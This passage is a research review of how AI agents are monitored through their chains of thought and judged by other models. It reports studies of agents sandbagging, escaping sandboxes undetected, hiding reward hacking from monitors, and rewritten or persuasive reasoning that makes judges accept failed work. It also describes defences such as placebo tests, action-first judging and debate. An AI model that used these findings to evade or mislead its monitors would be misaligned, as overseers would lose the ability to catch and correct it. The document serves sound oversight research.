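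The researchers grade only difficult tasks, because on an easy task the text may be a rationalisation that played no part in finding the answer. They also leave out wrong answers, because a confused model tends to write confused text, and the score would then partly measure ability. As an exception, a model that openly says it guessed on a multiple-choice question gets full marks for coverage. A model could exploit this by working out the answer internally and claiming to have guessed, so they advise checking that such claims are rare.

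To test the grader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the researchers damaged good chains of thought in known ways. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language cut its legibility score to between 0% and 50% of the maximum. Deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered coverage, often without affecting legibility. These checks show that the grader notices crude damage. They are weaker evidence that it would notice subtler omissions, such as the missing phone call, where the remaining text reads as if it were complete.

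Five models from 2025 scored between 97% and 100% for legibility and between 95% and 99% for coverage on hard science, mathematics and puzzle questions. The grader gave no chain of thought a legibility score below 2. For coverage, it flagged cases where Qwen3 235B seemed to guess a crucial step and hide the guess, and cases where DeepSeek-R1 left out most of the calculations.

Small differences between models mean little when scores are this close to the maximum. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro as the grader, Qwen3 235B's legibility fell from 97.3% to 93.6%, more than doubling its distance from a perfect score, though the order of the models hardly changed. Emmons and colleagues point out that the grader's ability determines which steps it considers trivial enough to skip. A strong grader may therefore give full marks to a text that a weaker monitor can't follow.

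### OpenAI's tests of whether monitors catch misbehaviour

A more direct approach is to give a monitor the evidence and count its mistakes. *Monitoring monitorability* (OpenAI, December 2025) does this with 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Each evaluation needs a fact about the agent's behaviour that the researchers can establish independently of the chain of thought, and OpenAI obtained these facts in three ways.

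In an intervention test, researchers change something in the agent's situation, for example by adding a hint to a question, and compare its behaviour with and without the change. The monitor has to tell whether the change affected the agent. In a process test, the agent works on a problem that it can solve in only a few ways, and the monitor has to identify which one it used. In an outcome-property test, the monitor has to judge something that the result reveals, such as whether a coding agent cheated on a task that had no honest solution, or completed a harmful side task. Outcome-property tests are closest to a monitor's real work, but researchers often have to use rough rules to decide whether the agent misbehaved. If a rule gives the wrong answer, they count the monitor's correct verdict as an error.

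The main metric multiplies the monitor's success rates on the two kinds of case:

monitorability score = share of misbehaving runs flagged × share of harmless runs cleared

A monitor that flags 80% of misbehaving runs and clears 90% of harmless ones scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0, and one that flags runs at random half the time scores 0.25.

The score doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise in use, because that depends on how rare misbehaviour is. If ten of 10,000 runs were harmful, the monitor that scored 0.72 would catch eight and raise 999 false alarms. An overseer would need a second, more careful check on every run the monitor flagged.

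Monitors did substantially better when they could read the chain of thought, and most of the models were fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer reasoning generally made an agent easier to monitor, so developers could run a smaller model that reasons for longer instead of a large model that reasons little. They would get similar ability and better monitorability, but pay more for computing.

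Giving a weak monitor longer to think helped more when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only a list of actions, presumably because the list contains less to find.

Follow-up questions also improved detection, and an overseer could save resources by asking them only about suspicious runs. But an agent answering them would then have reason to think it was under suspicion.

In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI systems, suggests that developers could use measurements of monitorability to decide how much monitoring, and what kind, a powerful agent needs. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that monitors do worse against prepared adversaries than on standard tests, so an average over cooperative agents isn't enough for this decision.

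### When a model needs to write its reasoning down

Monitoring works best when the agent can't do the task without writing down its reasoning. A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of steps in a row before producing the next token. Once it writes down an intermediate result, that result goes back in at the first layer and the model can build on it. The model therefore has to write down intermediate results to complete a long calculation in which each step depends on the previous one.

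This argument covers only tasks the model can't do without writing out its reasoning. Sabotaging a large project without breaking it takes a lot of reasoning, so the plan is likely to show in the text. Misbehaviour that takes little thought, such as deleting a failing test, may leave no trace there, and the monitor then has to find it in the agent's actions.

Models also write down reasoning they don't strictly need, out of habits learned in training. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, called the resulting chance to monitor models "new and fragile". Training can change a habit more easily than it can overcome a limit on computation. But a developer can also raise that limit, for example by building a model that feeds its internal state back into itself without turning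 it into words (latent reasoning).

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed in September 2026 that companies report a measure of this limit for all their most capable models, including internal prototypes. The measure, opaque serial depth, is roughly the number of consecutive steps a model can compute without any readable text in between. Outsiders could verify the reports by interviewing employees, so companies wouldn't have to reveal their designs.

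### Harder problems without written working

Taylor and colleagues at AISI have been tracking these limits in tests before models are released. They found that many of the properties that support monitoring are weakening, some faster than expected.

One test measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working. It rates difficulty by how long a problem would take a strong competition student. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. No model in AISI's earlier tests had solved problems rated above about 6 minutes.

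Other researchers found something similar on a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measured the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. The rough estimate was 15 to 40 minutes, with a wide possible range of 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all of the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade. Astra, released in September 2026, also did much better than earlier models on puzzles that require many steps in sequence, the kind of task that was supposed to require written reasoning.

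These results affect how to interpret a coverage score. Google DeepMind's method assumes that its tasks are too hard for a model to solve without writing out its reasoning. Some of the tasks came from AIME, a school mathematics competition that allows an average of 12 minutes per question, and a model may now be able to solve many of those questions without writing anything. Such a model could still write out a perfect solution and earn full marks for coverage, but an overseer could no longer infer that the model had used that solution to reach its answer. To keep that inference sound, the tasks would have to get harder as models improve.

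Mathematics problems are an imperfect guide to monitoring, because a model that can do algebra internally may still need to write to plan a long deception. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra, OpenAI similarly suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely confined to tasks that need less reasoning, because it found no evidence of hidden reasoning inside ordinary-looking text.

### Control over what the text contains

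A model that has to write may still be able to choose what it writes, an ability that researchers call controllability. Early in 2026, *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* reported tests in which 13 models received a problem and an instruction about their reasoning, such as to leave something out, add something or change the style. The models rarely managed to follow the instruction. Larger models had more control, while longer reasoning reduced it. Control fell more than tenfold during the training of one small open model, OLMo-3-7B. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at that point.

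By September, OpenAI had found that Astra controlled its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information. When told to evade the monitors, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. AISI also found in its tests that recent models are better at leaving out specified content when told to, though they still have difficulty sustaining this when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words. These findings all concern models following an instruction, and 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

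In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI found that models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without a chain of thought, as did models with certain changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase controllability. This seems to conflict with the fall in controllability in OLMo-3-7B, so the effect of reinforcement learning probably depends on the model and the tasks it is trained on. Pachocki and colleagues call both measures, reasoning without a chain of thought and controllability, imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

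That expectation differs from OpenAI's December 2025 finding that reinforcement learning, at the largest scale then in use, had not materially reduced monitorability. The 2025 study measured what monitors could detect, while the later work measured abilities that a model could use to escape detection, which an agent may have but seldom use.

### Awareness of tests and monitors

AISI found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This makes it hard to check whether suspicion changes the model's behaviour, because there are few cases without that suspicion to compare against. The figure also doesn't prove that the model can recognise tests, since it might be just as suspicious of ordinary users. Measuring how often it raises the possibility in real conversations would help show whether it is.

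AISI also tested a monitor that could see agents' actions but not their reasoning. The agents had to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. A newer model, which AISI calls DERWENT without naming its developer, did so in 32%, so the rate doesn't rise steadily from model to model.

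The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused the task, which were 64% of its runs across the whole test. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs there. Anthropic's safeguards were also switched off, so the result mostly measures the model's ability to escape undetected, not its willingness to try. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, which again suggests that long, difficult misbehaviour is easier to catch than short, simple misbehaviour.

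### Better alignment with less monitorability

OpenAI reports that Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Flags may fall because the model misbehaves less or because the monitor misses more. If Sol misbehaved in 100 runs and the monitor caught 80 of them, Astra would receive half as many flags if it misbehaved in 50 runs and the monitor caught the same share, or if it misbehaved in 100 runs but left enough out of its reasoning that the monitor caught only 40.

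OpenAI has other evidence for the better explanation, including evaluations in which Astra respected security boundaries more reliably. It also doesn't use monitoring as its main protection. According to the model's safety documentation, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, there is no substitute for the alignment of the model itself. But the post argues that OpenAI downplays how much monitorability it has lost. The disagreement matters because developers use monitors partly to check whether alignment has worked. As monitors weaken, claims about alignment have to rest more on tests that don't depend on the model's own account.

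OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had extended its monitoring to every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra. The account separately discusses how to monitor agents without giving them an incentive to obfuscate.

### What happens when developers train against a monitor

The concern about incentives goes back to *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a March 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. It studied agents learning to program by reinforcement learning. Some learned to earn the reward without doing the task (reward hacking), for example by making the tests trivial or extracting the answer from compiled reference code. Here too, monitors were often far more effective when they could read the agent's reasoning, and GPT-4o worked well as the monitor even though the agent was the stronger model.

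The obvious next step was to penalise an agent whenever the monitor objected to its reasoning. In simplified form, the agent's reward becomes:

reward = task reward − penalty × monitor's suspicion of the reasoning

An agent can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by cheating without writing about it. Suppose an honest attempt earns an average of 0.3 because the task is hard, cheating earns 1, and the penalty for cheating openly is 0.8. Open cheating then earns only 0.2, so training first pushes the agent towards honesty. But if the agent ever cheats without mentioning it, it earns the full 1, and training reinforces that instead.

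Baker and colleagues found that a limited amount of this training reduced misbehaviour. With more of it, agents kept cheating but their reasoning no longer showed it, which the researchers called obfuscated reward hacking. The monitor flags less in both cases, so a developer who watched only the flags would think the problem was solved. To tell the cases apart, the developer needs evidence that wasn't used in the training, such as hidden tests or a careful inspection of the code.

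The researchers recommended that developers avoid putting strong optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, even if the resulting model is less capable or less well-behaved. They called this trade-off a "monitorability tax". Emmons and colleagues advise against training on legibility and coverage scores for a related reason. A model could learn to satisfy the grader without preserving either property.

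Even if developers keep the monitor out of the reward formula, they can still select for reasoning that doesn't set it off. This happens when they repeatedly discard versions of a model that set off alarms and keep those that don't. The effect is weaker than that of including the monitor in the reward, because it acts on a few versions instead of millions of individual answers. But developers can hardly avoid it altogether if they intend to act on what their monitors find.

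### Whether to optimise reasoning for its reader

The case for leaving the chain of thought alone was strongest when models had to use it. Pachocki and colleagues' results weaken that case because better initial training and new architectures can reduce the need for written reasoning, so a developer may lose that reasoning even if it never trains against a monitor or otherwise puts pressure on the text. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), for which AISI interviewed outside experts, reports disagreement about whether developers should train models to remain open to oversight as they need written reasoning less.

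Developers may also have other reasons to train the reasoning itself. In process supervision, they reward good steps as well as good answers, which could make a model safer. *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says this might be the right approach even if it makes the text less useful to monitors. Other researchers have trained models to write solutions that a small verifier can check.

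*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) makes monitorability the objective of post-training. Hase and Potts's training with planted cues, which greatly improved a monitor's score, also suggests that monitorability can be trained. Baker and colleagues' penalty depended on how suspicious the text looked, so a model could avoid it by leaving out suspicious reasoning. Hase and Potts instead rewarded text that made the model predictable, so leaving out a cue that had changed the answer would usually reduce the model's reward.

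The approach requires cases where the developer already knows what influenced the model. A developer can plant a cue and check its effect, but can't easily do the same for a motive nobody has thought of. Hase and Potts's weaker results for cues that warned against an answer suggest that openness about one kind of influence may not extend to others. A model might also learn to be open only in situations that resemble its training. To check for this, developers would have to test it on kinds of misbehaviour excluded from training, using a monitor that had not supplied the training reward.

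Competition makes it harder for any company to accept a less capable model in exchange for readable reasoning. The Next Web's *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (2026) reports that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has warned of a race toward AI that can't be monitored. He also co-wrote the 2025 position paper, which asked developers to evaluate monitorability and publish the results. The European Union's code of practice now calls for developers to report on monitorability to the EU's AI Office.

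## Persuasiveness: explanations that make an AI judge less accurate

An explanation may help a judge decide better by giving it evidence, or it may only make the judge more likely to accept whatever it is judging. Both effects can increase approvals, so they are easy to confuse.

Explanations can provide evidence, which is why monitors usually catch more when they can read an agent's reasoning. In OpenAI's example, a bug hidden in 10,000 lines of new code would be much easier to detect if the agent had written "Let's hack" in its chain of thought. The quality of the reasoning can be informative too. Flechner, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models score sixty reasoning patterns in more than 55,000 written justifications for forecasts, and the scores predicted how accurate the forecasts were.

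### How accuracy can rise while detection falls

Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 refunds proposed by a customer-service agent, and 100 of them break the company's rules.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Proper refunds approved (of 900) | 810 | 882 |
| Improper refunds blocked (of 100) | 80 | 50 |
| Correct decisions (of 1,000) | 890 | 932 |

The explanations raise accuracy from 89% to 93.2%, but the company pays 30 more improper refunds. Accuracy goes up because proper refunds are nine times as common. If b is the share of bad cases, then:

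change in accuracy = (1 − b) × gain on good cases − b × loss on bad cases

Here accuracy rises by 8 percentage points on good cases and falls by 30 on bad cases, so overall accuracy rises whenever fewer than 8/38 of the cases, or about 21%, are bad.

Useful evidence would help the judge tell proper refunds from improper ones. In the table, the judge approves more of both, which suggests that the explanations mainly made it more accepting. That isn't proof, because an overly strict judge could improve just by approving more of everything. A placebo, which looks like a real explanation but contains no information about the case, helps separate the two effects.

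### Energy forecasts with and without explanations

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of writing explanations that had earlier scored highly for plausibility, coherence and comprehensibility. A statistical model forecast a French household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 received a breakdown of how much each input had contributed to a forecast and turned it into at most 200 words of prose. The same two models then made 2,730 judgments in five experiments.

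| Judge's task | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate how wrong the forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| Same task, with a placebo for comparison | 45.0% | 47.9% (placebo: 45.8%) |
| Predict how the forecast changes with its inputs | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five examples | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise a reliable forecast | 95.0% | 98.3% |
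| Recognise an unreliable forecast | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the differences in the first four rows was statistically significant. In the placebo experiment, the judge sometimes read an explanation of a different week's forecast. The judge's average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with the real one and 3.90 with the placebo. The researchers conclude that text raised the judge's confidence whatever it was about.

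The evidence on confidence is fairly weak. The increase was about a tenth of a point, and the placebo's effect narrowly missed statistical significance. In the first experiment, the explanation did not clearly raise confidence more than the numbers it put into words. The results also do not rule out a modest benefit to accuracy, since accuracy rose slightly in three of the first four experiments and the samples were small.

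The fifth experiment gave a clearer result. The researchers altered the record of recent electricity use, making it unusually low before winter weeks and unusually high before summer ones. The forecasts based on these false inputs were unreliable. The explanations faithfully described how the model made them, but halved the share of these forecasts that the judges recognised as unreliable.

This harm could easily go unnoticed in an ordinary evaluation. By the figures in the last two rows, overall accuracy would rise whenever fewer than about 18% of forecasts were unreliable. If 5% were unreliable, accuracy would rise from 91.8% to 94.1%, although the small gain on reliable forecasts could be due to chance. The fifth experiment had no placebo, so it can't show whether the mere presence of text reassured the judges or the prose made odd numbers sound normal. Both judges are also old models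 now, and a stronger one might notice the problem.

People can also rely too much on explanations. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* describes a study of people screening entries to a social impact competition run through MIT Solve. Recommendations from a language model improved their decisions, but recommendations with a narrative explanation did not, even though people followed them more often. People who saw the explanations were also less likely to challenge wrong advice. Sending a doubtful case to a human reviewer may therefore not help much if the reviewer reads the same persuasive text.

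### Reasoning that changes the verdict on the same actions

Researchers test whether an agent's reasoning can mislead a judge by changing the reasoning and keeping the actions fixed. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) did this with 800 recorded attempts at web tasks, such as booking a room, and nine models as judges. The judges also saw the agent's actions and screenshots of the web pages. When the researchers added false claims of progress to the reasoning, the share of failed attempts that GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted rose by 20 to 30 percentage points. Changing only the style had a smaller effect, typically 5 to 10 points.

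In one attempt, the agent selected the wrong check-in date, and Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly marked the attempt as a failure. After the researchers inserted a claim into the agent's reasoning that the date was right, the model changed its verdict to success. A judge's accuracy on the original reasoning did not reliably predict how well it resisted such claims.

A model's reasoning can also lead a monitor to reverse a correct verdict. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), a small monitor checked a model's answers against a set of rules, once with the model's reasoning and once without it. In some cases, it flagged a violation from the answer alone but accepted the same answer when it could also read the reasoning. These reversals became more common as the model went through more reinforcement learning. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most 2 of 60 cases,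 but according to the paper, developers usually choose monitors much smaller than the models they watch.

Brodsky (2026) brought the problem to a wider audience in September 2026 with a Science News article, *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*. The article covered research on how AI monitors may miss misbehaviour when little except the agent's reasoning would reveal it. Shiromani and Richter (2026), in *A False Average*, measured how large this failure can be.

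The study started with 1,095 runs in which a coding agent had passed a task's automatic check without doing the intended work. About 77% of these hacks were evident from the commands. In the other 23%, the commands looked like ordinary work, and a monitor caught the hack only if it could read the agent's reasoning. A language model then rewrote the reasoning to make the work sound honest, leaving every command and output unchanged.

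| Hacks | Caught with original reasoning | Caught with rewritten reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 98% | 73% |
| Visible in the actions | 100% | 92% |
| Detectable only from the reasoning | 96% | 4% |

As a control, the researchers paraphrased the reasoning without changing its meaning. On a small sample of the hacks in the last row, this lowered the share caught only from 91% to 85%, so editing alone explains little of the steep drop in detection.

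The collapse partly results from how the researchers defined that group. A monitor that sees only the actions misses these hacks, so the rewriting removed the only clue and the monitor did about as badly as it would with no reasoning at all. The middle row is better evidence of persuasion, because the monitor missed 8% of those hacks even though the actions revealed them.

Agents don't seem to do this effectively on their own yet. Shiromani and Richter told three agents to cheat on 27 tasks and describe their work innocently. The monitor caught all 127 resulting hacks, and still caught 124 after the researchers applied the same rewriting. However, its alarm threshold was so low that it also flagged between 8% and 26% of honest runs, depending on the agent.

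An agent's ordinary account of its work may have no effect on the judge. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) tested this with code that 21 agents wrote to fix 100 software issues. Each judge assessed the code alone, with the agent's closing message, and with a placebo message that the same agent had written about another issue. With the real message, the share of failed fixes that the judge accepted fell by 1.5 percentage points for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 0.5 for GPT-5 mini, and rose by 0.6 for GPT-6 Sol. None of these changes was statistically significant, and the data make an increase of more than about 3.5 points unlikely. The agents had not written these messages to mislead a judge, which may explain why the results differ from those of the other experiments.

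Work can mislead a judge even without an explanation. In Li's main experiment, the judges saw only the code and typically accepted between 40% and 66% of failed fixes. They were more likely to accept a failed fix if it came from a stronger agent.

### Length, order, tone and authority

Judges sometimes prefer their own outputs, and they can also be swayed by an answer's length, position or tone, or by an apparent expert source. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested three judges on pairs of answers in which such a cue favoured the wrong one. The first four rows below show how often each judge still chose the right answer. The last row shows how often each judge gave the same verdict after the two answers swapped places.

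| Cue | Claude Opus 4.6 | gpt-oss-120b | Gemma 4 26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 94.0% | 95.0% | 76.4% |
| Confident wording | 99.0% | 92.4% | 92.8% |
| Professional formatting | 97.6% | 95.2% | 91.2% |
| Invented citations and experts | 78.8% | 71.2% | 51.0% |
| Order of the answers | 87.4% | 80.0% | 83.7% |

Invented authority misled the judges by far the most, leaving Gemma no more accurate than chance. Confident wording hardly affected Claude. The study doesn't compare these figures with the judges' accuracy on unaltered pairs, so some of the errors may be unrelated to the cues.

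A judge may also change its verdict when it receives exactly the same prompt twice. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, subtract this ordinary inconsistency:

excess = share of verdicts changed by the cue − share changed by repeating the prompt

If swapping the answers changes 9% of verdicts and repeating the prompt changes 4%, the excess is 5 percentage points. The researchers found that the order of the answers hardly affected the verdicts of language model judges from 2026. Yin and colleagues didn't subtract the changes that occur when the prompt is repeated, which may be one reason order looks more important in their results.

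The same study tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. One was Jev, which scored feature labels in Chen's experiments. All eight changed some verdicts when the answers swapped places. For a typical model, rewriting the better answer in an emotional tone cut accuracy from 99% to 42%. Well-calibrated models, whose probabilities match how often they are right, still made such errors. The typed decision models cost 37 times less than the language model judges from 2026, so developers have a strong incentive to use them.

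Studies disagree about whether AI judges favour longer answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured a length bias below 0.011 in all 21 judges, but used only one grading prompt and one way of varying length. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges, including Llama, favoured answers padded with filler, while Claude favoured shorter answers and GPT-4o was almost neutral. Developers therefore need to test the particular judge they plan to use.

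If a developer can anticipate a cue, warning the judge about it often helps. A warning about false authority raised accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Gemma. When Yin and colleagues instead had Claude review its verdict, accuracy reached only 84.4%. Its reviews typically identified the citation as invented but still described the original verdict as unbiased. When the cue was length, reviewing the verdict worked better than a warning for all three judges.

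### Judging the actions first

A more general safeguard is to get a verdict on the actions before the judge sees the explanation. The overseer can then raise an alarm if either that verdict or a later one is unfavourable, so the explanation can add suspicion but not remove it. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, this rule would have kept the small monitor's correct verdicts.

Telling the judge to ignore the explanation is not enough. The overseer has to withhold it, which is easy to do with a fresh copy of the judge. Shiromani and Richter told a monitor to treat the agent's account as untrusted and consider only whether the commands accomplished the task. On hacks that only the reasoning had revealed, the monitor's average suspicion score was 0.84 with the original text and 0.14 with the rewritten text. The actions were identical, so the monitor was still using the account.

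The second reading is still worthwhile, because some misbehaviour shows only in the reasoning. But it adds false alarms. If each verdict wrongly flags 5% of honest runs, the two together could flag up to 10%. Two readings also can't recover a clue missing from both. When Shiromani and Richter combined scores from an action-only reading and a full reading, they caught at most 1% of the rewritten hacks that had depended on the reasoning.

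### Checking claims against the record

The overseer can also treat an explanation as a list of claims. A checker compares each claim with the part of the record that should confirm it and counts unsupported claims as unverified. This should catch invented progress, such as the false claim about the check-in date.

*Gaming the Judge* recommends checks of this kind, but its experiments tested simpler measures. A warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the effect of false claims on GPT-4o from 27 to 18 percentage points, and on o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 from 7.5 to 3. Giving the judge a list of requirements for the task had less consistent effects. When these measures made judges more resistant to false claims, the judges often also recognised fewer successful attempts.

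Checking an explanation against the record of a run fails when the record can't show whether its false claims are false. In *A False Average*, a separate judge found the rewritten reasoning almost exactly as accurate about commands and outputs as the original. The only falsehood was about the agent's intentions, which the record didn't show. A monitor that cross-checked the reasoning against the actions caught 5% of these hacks, and one that had seen two examples of such rewriting caught 20%. Information from outside the run helped more, and the monitor caught 48% when it had a genuine solution to the same task for comparison.

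The agent that paid an invoice without the required phone call presents the same difficulty, because what it wrote about the invoice was true. A checker could find the omission by starting from the company's rules and looking for evidence that the agent followed each one.

### Placebo controls and error rates on bad cases

A developer can find out how an explanation affects a judge by running each case three times: without an explanation, with the real one and with a placebo. The results then give two separate effects:

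effect of the content = result with real explanation − result with placebo

effect of the text's presence = result with placebo − result without explanation

In the refund example, the judge blocked 80 improper refunds without explanations and 50 with them. If it blocked 55 with a placebo, the presence of text would account for 25 of the 30 additional misses, and the explanations' content for the other 5. The developer should make the same calculation separately for proper refunds, because averaging the two groups would hide the problem again.

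A good placebo matches the real explanation in length and style. An explanation of another case usually does, and Chen's shuffled labels served a similar purpose. But a judge may notice that the text doesn't fit the case and become suspicious. The test would then underestimate how much the presence of a plausible text increases acceptance.

Whatever the judge reads, its developer should report how many bad cases it accepts separately from how many good cases it rejects. Shiromani and Richter also recommend a separate figure for bad cases that a monitor can't detect from the actions alone. Estimating these figures precisely requires many bad cases. In the tests with live agents, the monitor missed none of one agent's 21 hacks, but the 95% interval for the miss rate still extended to 15%.

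A judge's error rates on one agent may not apply to that agent's successor. Li compared coding agents with their newer versions and tried to correct the judges' scores using error rates measured on the older version. The correction made the comparison less accurate in 59 of 60 cases and increased the average error from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. Li recommends checking a sample of current work from both versions instead.

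## Arguments written for an AI judge and an AI opponent

A judge that reads a persuasive explanation has to find the faults without help. In a debate, a second model reads the same explanation and earns its reward by exposing them. This changes what the explainer has to write, because the opponent can point out any gap the judge would overlook.

### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed using debate to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, picks the model that gave the most true and useful information. One model's gain is the other's loss, which removes an incentive for them to cooperate against the judge.

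In one example, two debaters argue about where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to compare beaches, prices or temperatures. Each reply disputes only one claim, so the debate follows a single path through what could be a huge tree of arguments.

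This can make very large questions manageable. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are below about a million, and the judge has no time to count them. Alice must also give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong, so Bob picks a half with a wrong count and Alice divides it again. After 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge can check whether it is prime.

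Irving and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to prove that, with perfect play, a judge limited to fairly quick calculations can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the researchers present it only as an analogy for debates between real models.

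### Why lying should be harder than refuting a lie

The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. The argument for it runs roughly as follows:

1. Any argument for a false answer contains a step that is false, doesn't follow, or leaves out something decisive.
2. An opponent of equal ability can find that step.
3. The opponent gains by pointing it out.
4. The judge can recognise the flaw once the dispute has narrowed to it, and treats one flaw as enough to lose.
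5. Objections to an honest argument are themselves false, so the honest side can refute them in the same way.
6. The best strategy is therefore to defend the true answer, and training a model to win also trains it to be honest.

The rules of the game guarantee only that the opponent gains from exposing a flaw. Irving and colleagues say that whether the overall claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

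A debater may miss the flaw in its opponent's argument even if the two are equally able. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out that a debater is lying only if it disbelieves what it says. A debater that believes the false answer may defend it as well as its opponent defends the truth. If the debaters are copies of one model, they may share the false belief, so that neither looks for the flaw.

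Judges may also miss a flaw or be swayed by something else. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), human judges sided with the debater that exploited a cognitive bias about 62% of the time. When judges based their decision on inconsistencies in the arguments, they sided with that debater in only two of eight cases.

### What an opponent needs from an explanation

Suppose a buyer asks whether it may end a supply contract on 1 June, and the explainer replies, "Taken as a whole, the contract gives the buyer reasonable flexibility, so leaving in June should be fine." The opponent finds that clause 22 rules out termination in the first two years, and the contract is only a year old. But clause 22 doesn't contradict anything the explainer wrote, so the explainer can reply that reasonable flexibility is compatible with a minimum term and that the buyer's circumstances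 are unusual.

Now suppose the explainer has to write this instead:

1. Clause 9 says, "The buyer may terminate on 60 days' written notice."
2. The buyer gave written notice on 20 March.
3. 1 June is more than 60 days after 20 March.
4. No other clause restricts clause 9.

The opponent accepts the first three claims and disputes the fourth by quoting clause 22. The conclusion is still wrong, but the opponent can now show that it is, and the judge can settle the matter by reading one clause and the date of the contract.

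A debater that doesn't state its claims separately can avoid whatever its opponent attacks. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe seeing this in debates they ran between people. In response, they had each side list its claims and the other side object to particular ones, with the next round dealing with a single objection. A debater could still use true claims to suggest a false conclusion, so they also let the opponent dispute whether the claims, taken together, support the answer.

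Quotations give the two sides a shared record. Irving and colleagues note that two models can't usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody reveals the coin. A simple program can check that clause 9 contains the quoted words. It can't detect an important qualification that the explainer left out, but the opponent can quote it.

An explainer must also not be able to change its meaning unnoticed. If the opponent produces clause 22, the explainer might say that by "terminate" it only meant "reduce orders". Barnes and Christiano deal with this by saving a copy of the debater at each statement. The opponent can later question that copy, which has no access to anything said since, and quote any inconsistent answers.

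The 2018 experiment shows how much committing to a claim can matter. A small neural network had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random. In the debate, an honest player and a liar took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The honest player won 74.4% of games when the liar could leave its claim open, and 88.9% when the liar had to name one false digit at the start.

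Finally, each step must be small enough for the judge to settle. A claim such as "the proof in chapter 14 is valid" leaves the judge with another hard question. When evidence is only probable, the debater must state a level of confidence so that the opponent can attack an overstatement. If the honest debater gives a claim a 98% chance of being true and its opponent says 99.99%, a judge that simply rewards the higher number whenever the claim is true will favour the exaggeration 98% of the time. Barnes and Christiano instead score the accuracy of the stated probabilities.

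### Early experiments with hidden evidence

Early experiments usually gave the debaters a story that the judge could not read. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) had people debate in writing and quote from the story. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single expert argues for one answer. Shorter debates of one or two turns had previously shown no significant benefit.

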